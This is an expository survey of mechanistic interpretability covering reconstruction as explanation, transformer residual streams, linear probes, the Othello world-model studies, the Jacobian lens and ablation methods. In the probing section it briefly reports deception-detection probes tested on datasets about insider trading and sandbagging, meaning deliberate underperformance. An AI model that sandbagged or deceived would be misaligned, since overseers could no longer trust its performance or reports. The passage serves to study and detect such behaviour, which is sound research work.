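# Interpretability by reconstruction: explaining a model's output by rebuilding how it was computed

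## What it means to explain an output by rebuilding the computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, and the numbers that govern them come from training, not from a programmer. Anyone who has those numbers can compute exactly what the network will output for any input, but may still not know why it gives that output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary.

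*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes giving Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". One explanation could be that the training data contained a similar sentence and the model memorised its ending. Another could be the reason the model gives when asked, such as that Dallas is in Texas. A third could describe steps inside the network: activity that stands for Dallas produces activity that stands for Texas, which, together with activity that stands for "capital", raises the score of "Austin".

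These answers do not compete on equal terms. The training example accounts for how the network came to have the numbers it has, but it leaves open what happens when the prompt comes in. The stated reason is more text from the same network, so it is one more output to explain; it may be a perfectly correct piece of geography and still describe nothing that happened on the way to "Austin". Only the sequence of steps concerns the computation itself. (In this case Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of the two-step route and of a memorised shortcut, side by side.)

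### Why a copy is not enough

An answer of that last sort is a reconstruction, an account that reproduces the network's computation, or the portion of it behind some output, in fewer steps, each of which a person can read. Reproducing the computation is not enough to explain it. A perfect copy of the network completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin", agrees with the original on every other prompt, and breaks in the same way if someone damages the same part of both. But a person who did not know why the original gave "Austin" still would not know after watching the copy do it.

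The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945) that nobody can grasp any substantial part of the universe without abstraction, which means replacing that part with a model of similar but simpler structure (passage reprinted in Podnieks, *Philosophy of Modeling*, 2018). They also remarked that the best material model of a cat "is another, or preferably the same, cat". A model made more and more accurate eventually becomes a copy of the original and no longer helps us understand it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls this remark the Wiener paradox and treats an exact replica of a natural system as unattainable. A neural network, however, can be replicated exactly by copying a file, which makes the paradox harder to ignore.

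So a useful model must leave things out, and someone has to choose what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which matches the real car's shape but not its material. That choice works well for studying airflow but poorly for studying rust.

Leaving things out is not enough to make a reconstruction an explanation either. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie explanation closely to compression, since a good explanation uses regularities to say a lot briefly, but they add that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Similarly, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted that techniques for compressing image-recognition networks could not readily get below about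 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the results meant nothing to a human reader.

Lillicrap and Kording worried more deeply that many networks may have no short, readable account. They thought that people, at least as they are now, can understand only what is compact. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows how many rules unbeatable play would need in Go, and any short list a player learns leaves out rules that carry a great deal of information. A network that plays Go well has to contain that complexity. A network with general knowledge contains even more, because it holds facts about thousands of subjects that don't follow from a principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommended studying the architecture and the learning rule,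 which are compact enough to fit into a few pages of code.

Their argument gives strong reason to doubt that there is a short explanation of everything a large network can do, but much weaker reason to doubt that there is one for a single output. Whatever Claude 3.5 Haiku has stored about balloons presumably plays little part in the completion "Austin", so a reconstruction of that completion can omit it. Whether the rest is small enough to read is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ from prompt to prompt.

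### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models that researchers try to reconstruct are transformers, and reconstructing them relies on specific facts about how a transformer computes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations for the computation outlined below.

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt. The model uses the same weights for the Dallas prompt and a prompt about Oakland, so the whole difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" must appear in the activations.

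At each token's position the network keeps a running vector (a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones) called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the network looks up for that token. Then the layers follow one another, and each of them adds something to the stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its feed-forward part, or MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Because every step is an addition, the final state is the embedding plus everything that any layer has added:

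$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a share of attention to the current position and each earlier one, mixes their residual streams in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by a weight matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head attends is separable from what information it moves. In the Dallas prompt, the last token is "is", and the model must produce "Austin" from the stream at that position. The embedding of "is" contains nothing about Dallas, and the MLP works on each position separately, so any information about Dallas there must have come through an attention head. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a general proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components affect one another across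 layers and positions.

The MLP consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream, so a neuron with activation zero adds nothing.

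After the last layer the network multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If $u_{\text{Austin}}$ is the column of the unembedding that belongs to "Austin", the logit is

$$z_{\text{Austin}} = h_L \cdot u_{\text{Austin}} = h_0 \cdot u_{\text{Austin}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell \cdot u_{\text{Austin}} + m_\ell \cdot u_{\text{Austin}})$$

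and since $a_\ell$ is itself a sum over heads and $m_\ell$ a sum over neurons, the score splits into one direct contribution from each head, each neuron and the embedding. (There is a complication. Transformers also rescale the stream before each block and before the unembedding, and the split is exact only if one treats the scale on the given prompt as a constant.)

This sum shows how much each component contributed to the logit, but not why a given neuron was active. That neuron's activation depends non-linearly on everything added to the stream earlier, at this position and, through the heads, at others. One can substitute those dependencies into the formula, and theirs in turn, until a single enormous expression gives the logit in terms of the prompt. That expression is another copy of the model, written in mathematical notation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction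 to Language Models*, consider such an expression and judge it useless, on its own, for explaining what the network does in a specific context.

### One output or many, and "rather than what?"

The question "Why did the model say Austin?" may be about a single event, in which case the answer covers one prompt and one token. Researchers call this a local explanation. The question may instead be about a behaviour, namely how the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. The answer then also has to hold for Oakland and Chicago, and for wordings that nobody has tried.

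An explanation that is correct for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. The model might work out the state first when asked about Dallas, but have memorised the answer for a more famous city. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe their cases as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Conversely, an account that fits a thousand prompts well on average may be wrong about the one prompt that someone needs explained.

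The answer to a "why" question also depends on the alternative being considered. The model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because the prompt named Dallas rather than Oakland, and it answered "Austin" rather than "Texas" because the prompt asked for a capital. Both explanations are true of the same completion, but they point to different parts of the network. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the internal activity for Texas with activity for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This explains why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but has little bearing on why it didn't answer "Texas".

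The logits make the contrast exact. Under softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, and that difference splits up in the same way as a single logit does:

$$z_{\text{Austin}} - z_{\text{Sacramento}} = h_L \cdot (u_{\text{Austin}} - u_{\text{Sacramento}})$$

Suppose one attention head adds 4 to the logit of every state capital, and a group of neurons adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and nothing to that of "Sacramento". If the question is "why Austin?", the head is the larger part of the answer. But the head doesn't explain why the model prefers "Austin" to "Sacramento", because it raises both logits equally. The neurons explain that preference. If nothing else separates the two tokens, the difference of 3 makes "Austin" about twenty times as probable. An experimenter who doesn't specify the comparison can therefore make a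 correct measurement and report it as the answer to the wrong question.

### How much a method can establish

Methods for taking a network apart support claims of quite different strengths, and much confusion comes from running one experiment but drawing a conclusion that would require another.

The weakest claim is that some information is present in the activations. A researcher trains a small classifier on the activations at the word "is" and finds that it can recover "Texas". Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. A network may likewise carry information that never affects its output.

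To show that a part is needed, a researcher has to interfere with it, for example by removing an activation or overwriting it with an average, and find that the model no longer ranks "Austin" first. This fits the view of causation that Millière and Buckner adopt from the philosophy of science, in which altering a cause while holding everything else fixed changes the effect. But a part can be necessary for reasons that don't explain this particular answer. If a head supports grammatical English in general, removing it will damage the answer about Dallas along with every other answer.

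A more informative experiment tests whether the part carries the difference between two outputs. In Millière and Buckner's example, the prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The researcher stores an activation from the run on France and inserts it into the run on Germany. If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that activation held something specific to the country. The grammar head from the last paragraph would fail this test because it does the same thing in both runs. Success is also relevant to whether the activation "represents" the country. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, say that an activation represents a property only if it carries information about that property, the network uses it, and it can misrepresent, meaning that an intervention can make the network treat an input as having a property it lacks.

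The researcher still has to check whether any parts are missing. To do this, they keep the proposed set of parts, usually called a circuit, disable everything else, and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the parts together reproduce the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested.

Even then, the reconstruction may work differently from the original. A table that pairs each large American city with its state's capital would match a two-step network on every city in the table, but it would skip the step of identifying the state, such as Texas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer to closely match the network's actual activations there. The table fails this test because it has no intermediate values. A perfect copy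 of the network passes but is no easier to read than the original, so faithfulness and readability have to be judged separately. How close the match must be depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee that a model will never do a certain thing needs a closer match than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour, so the same reconstruction may be good enough for one and useless to the other.

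## Probing: testing whether information is present

If a network has computed that Dallas is in Texas, its activations should differ from those for a city in California. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such differences. It takes the activations from one layer as input and predicts some property of the text, such as the state a city is in or the part of speech of a word. If it predicts well on text it wasn't trained on, the activations contained information about the property.

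Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear form of the method and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ has one row for each possible answer. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log \hat{p}_y$ over the training examples, where $\hat{p}_y$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The network's own weights stay frozen. When there are only two answers, the probe needs a single score, $w \cdot h + b$, so its output depends only on the component of the activations $h$ along the direction $w$.

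Alain and Bengio trained probes on successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the category of each picture. The probes' error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The later layers can't have added information about the picture, because each layer computes its output from the one before. They only made the information easier for a linear classifier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image data. The dump holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. "Present" therefore means readable by a certain kind of probe, and a probe may fail because it is too weak, even when the information is there.

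A probe by itself shows only that a property is decodable, meaning that some probe can recover it from the activations. We need interventions to show whether the network uses the property and whether the activations represent it in Harding's sense.

### From labelled prompts to a held-out score

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. XSTest is a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain the same alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with an unsafe prompt about killing a person.

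Tsatsos ran each prompt through a base model, recorded the residual stream after one layer, and averaged it over the prompt's last eight tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 4,096 numbers per prompt. After rescaling each number to a common spread, Tsatsos fitted a logistic regression, the two-answer version of the formula above. The prompts were split into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts. The probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, rotating the held-out group so that every test used types of prompt that were absent from the training data.

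Tsatsos measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). To check whether the words alone gave the answer away, Tsatsos trained a second classifier on just the text. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher across four models, so on these prompts the activations gave a linear classifier information that counts of words or letter sequences did not.

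### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe has adjustable numbers of its own, and with enough of them it can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, an early language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence it appears in. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept it fixed, so "run" might get label 17 in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising the word from its vector and memorising its label.

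They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was a tenth of a point more accurate on parts of speech, but its result is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it could do nearly as well on random labels. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual remedy for overly complex probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

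The control can also change a conclusion about which layer holds the information. Probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have had higher accuracy because a probe can easily identify the word there.

The right control for a probe depends on what other information could explain its score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe might score well just by picking up on a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position.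 All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Random labels cannot test whether a network learned a property or uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is fair if "encode" means "make decodable". Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. They generated inputs from two hidden numbers and passed the inputs through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. This happens because a wide random layer computes so many different functions of its input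 that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth target.

The two networks differed when Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the prediction and used the hidden numbers to predict the activations. At a width of 1,024 units, the two numbers linearly accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in the untrained network. Pretrained vision models fell between these extremes. This test is demanding for a language model because the model has to keep track of many things at once, and any one of them may account for a small share of the activations and still matter.

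### New kinds of input

A probe that passes its controls may still have learned a proxy, a feature that correlates with the property in the training data but not elsewhere. Tsatsos tested the harmfulness probes on 2,474 prompts from other sources. Their lead over the text-only classifier now ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Tsatsos also cites a more negative result from Wang and colleagues (2026), whose probes for malicious inputs did no better than word counts, and both failed on new data.

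Probes for other properties show a similar pattern. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes that estimate a model's confidence and found that they carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. It cites two 2025 studies that found the same problem. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their writing, but the probes failed on collections of texts they had not been trained on.

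When a probe fails to transfer, the activations may still contain a more general signal. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets the probes had not trained on. They restricted the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, a probe trained on the old data performed almost as well as one trained directly on the new data. But the right components are hard to choose. When a language model picked components by reading the examples that activated each one most and least, its choice closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also got better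 transfer by training probes on a few directions that separate the personas a model can adopt. Ordinary training can therefore find a direction tied to one dataset even when a more general one is available.

Probes have so far been less affected by a change of model. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model, both trained further from the same base model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027.

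### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted the information a probe relies on to test whether the model uses it. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, then used a projection to remove the components along the directions the probe used. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

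Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in this test, where the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
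|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

Part of speech clearly matters to word prediction, since removing it hurts far more than the random deletion does. The figures for grammatical relations are weaker evidence than they look, because removing that information deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and deleting almost any 738 would have ruined the predictions.

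A probe finds phrase boundaries with 85% accuracy, against 59% for a constant guess, yet deleting them does no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with the damage from deletion. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, with only a remnant left by the last layer. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point. The method also misses information that a linear probe can't find, and it removes anything correlated with the information it deletes. For fine-grained part of speech, giving the model the correct labels and retraining its final layer restored accuracy to 92.68%, which suggests that little else of importance had been lost.

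### The Othello network

Probing works best when the researcher knows exactly what there is to find. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", with no board or rules, and the network learned to predict a legal next move. On games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing the transcripts does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a network whose training data excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

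Naming a legal move normally requires knowing where the discs are, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the residual stream. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network, and they concluded that the trained network stored the board in a non-linear form.

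Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, marking each tile as empty, holding a disc of the player to move ("mine") or holding a disc of the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for linear probes for black and white.

A linear probe did poorly with the old labels because a disc's colour depends on a product of two quantities. Suppose the network stores $s = 1$ for a tile that is "mine" and $s = -1$ for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be $1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc is then black exactly when $s \times t = 1$. A probe with a hidden layer can compute this product, but a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of $s$ and $t$. The 75% accuracy is consistent with this. About half the tiles are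 empty on average, so a probe that can tell empty tiles from full ones but guesses the colour would be right about three times in four. Labelling tiles "mine" and "yours" also suits the game, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

Both teams then edited the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step, at each of the last five layers, until the output of their non-linear probe changed for one chosen tile. If the edited board allowed $N$ legal moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. After the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they judged the unedited predictions against the edited board. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 against 2.59), for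 which the network could not have memorised a reply. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect much more simply, by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02.

The Othello results meet Harding's definition of representation, since the activations carry information about the board, the model's moves depend on that information, and an experimenter can make the activations misrepresent the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) calls the Othello work the canonical evidence for such internal models and cites similar findings in networks that play chess.

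The represented board still does not fully explain the moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the represented board still changed the moves in this phase, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to compute a move, including simpler ones that are enough when few tiles are empty.

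### Readouts that need no labels

The obvious labels for Othello, black and white, gave the wrong idea of how the network stored the board. Nobody has a complete list of properties to test for in a language model, but one option is to use the model's own vocabulary as the labels. The logit lens, an older technique, does this by multiplying the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This produces a ranking of tokens, which is often unreadable in early layers because a direction there may not mean the same thing as it does in the final layer.

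Anthropic's researchers published a correction for this in 2026, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes for a tiny change in each number of an input. Here the input is the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final residual stream $h_{L,t'}$, where $t'$ is that position or a later one. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

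$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding, and sorts the tokens by score. $J_\ell$ is an average over prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a general tendency to produce a word with how the model uses the activation in that particular prompt. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this method is the same as the logit lens.

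For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along the "spider" direction with one along the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some "8".

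A further test compared the lens with ordinary probes. For 90 prompts, the researchers averaged activations to build a probe direction for the middle step, then split it into two parts. The first part, a combination of up to 25 lens directions, accounted for roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. Most of a probe's direction can therefore have little to do with the answer.

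The lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the network. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gets clearer readouts there by changing how the calculation passes backwards through the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) built that change into the J++ lens. They also changed how the Jacobians are averaged, because the original lens gives every position equal weight, including positions whose Jacobians are very noisy. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their evaluations, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either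 earlier lens, though they describe this result as preliminary.

It is less clear how well these results carry over to other models. A forum post, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports trying and failing to reproduce the original lens's results on that much smaller and older model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, concludes that the lens finds something significant inside models, but warns against reading too much into explanations made after the fact.

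### Where the information came from and where it goes

In the Othello network, a probe can tell empty tiles from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% just after them. The probe locates this change but doesn't explain it, so Nanda and colleagues had to examine the weights. They multiplied each move's embedding by the matrices an attention head uses to pass information on, and found that the result pointed almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (an average cosine of −0.86). The heads were sending later positions information about which tiles had already received a disc.

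A probe also can't show what the network goes on to do with information. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and set four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether it switches language partway through. The Jacobian lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks. But when the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, yet still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

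An empty readout also doesn't show that the information is missing. The same researchers had the model continue texts with lines of a fixed width, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. The model broke its lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared, and swapping them changed what the model wrote, only when the researchers asked for the count.

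## Ablation: testing whether a part is needed

Ablation tests whether an output depends on a given part of the network, which a probe can't show. The researcher overwrites that part's activation, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the output changes. The reasoning comes from studies of brain injury. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) summarises it, if damage to a region impairs a behaviour, researchers assume that the region helps produce that behaviour.

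To ablate, or remove, a part of a network, the researcher has to choose a value to replace its output, because later layers still need a value there as input.

### What to put in the part's place

Here $c(x)$ is the activation of a part $c$ on prompt $x$, and $M(x;\, c \leftarrow a)$ is the model's output when the researcher sets that activation to $a$.

Zero ablation sets $a = 0$ to test whether the network depends on the part producing any output at all. However, zero may be far from any value the part normally takes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant part can disrupt relevant ones because all parts share the residual stream. One missing contribution can therefore put later layers in a state that never arose in training.

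Mean ablation sets $a$ to the average of $c(x')$ over a reference set of prompts. This preserves whatever the part does the same way on every prompt, so it tests whether the output depends on how the part's activation varies. The average may be abnormal. If a neuron's activation is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never takes.

Resampling ablation sets $a = c(x')$, where $x'$ is another prompt drawn at random. It tests whether the output depends on the part having its activation for the original prompt. The replacement is always a value that the part can produce, but it may be inconsistent with the network's other activations. For example, one head may have its activation from a prompt about Oakland while the rest of the network processes a prompt about Dallas. The result also varies with the prompt drawn, so researchers average over several draws.

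Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied all three methods to the same neurons. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Zeroing twelve selected MLP neurons cut the model's margin (the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages, or with their values from another capital question, changed almost nothing. These activations were typically around 2.5 and differed from the average by only about 0.12. The margin depended on these neurons being active, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information specific to Paris or Stockholm.

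Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the rest of the network needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the network treat the prompt as a different one or leaves it with a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects how important the part is. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they proposed optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least harm:

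$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \underset{x}{\text{average}} \; L\big(M(x;\, c \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the altered output is from the original, and the average is over a task's prompts. Optimal ablation measures how well the rest of the network could do, at best, if the part carried no information about the prompt. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from particular constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value.

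Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task in which it must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from the older methods comes from the replacement values they use.

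The optimal constant may still be a value that the part never produces, and Li and Janson accept that every available value might convey misleading information. Researchers find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses constants found this way to search for circuits.

The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that zero and mean ablation of whole circuits caused highly correlated drops in accuracy. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice can change which of two proposed circuits scores higher.

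### Spare parts and joint requirements

Suppose a model scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one, and two parts, A and B, account for the whole margin. Either part is enough in one version of the model, while both are required in another.

| Parts working | Margin if either is enough | Margin if both are required |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 |
| A only | 3 | 0 |
| B only | 3 | 0 |
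| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When either part alone is enough, removing just A or just B changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. When both are required, removing either one eliminates the whole 3-point margin. Each part then appears responsible for all 3 points, and adding their effects gives 6, twice the actual margin.

Removing both parts at once reveals which situation the researcher is in. If $d$ is the damage from a removal, the interaction between the parts is

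$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$$

The interaction is $3 - 0 - 0 = 3$ when either part is enough and $3 - 3 - 3 = -3$ when both are required. If the interaction is zero, the effects add up, and it makes sense to speak of each part's share. Yavuz tested this for the twelve neurons by zeroing all 4,096 subsets of them and found that the effects were almost perfectly additive.

When the parts' separate effects don't sum to the total effect, we need a convention for dividing the credit. One is the Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be removed. It gives each part 1.5 points in both versions of the model. These shares sum to 3, but they no longer show whether the model has a spare part.

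A large effect from a single ablation therefore shows that the model needs the part when everything else is in place. It doesn't show how much the part contributes to the result, and a null effect doesn't show that the part contributes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that other measurements on the intact network may not help either, because a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant part. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with the main parts working and once with them removed, and looks for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect in the second case.

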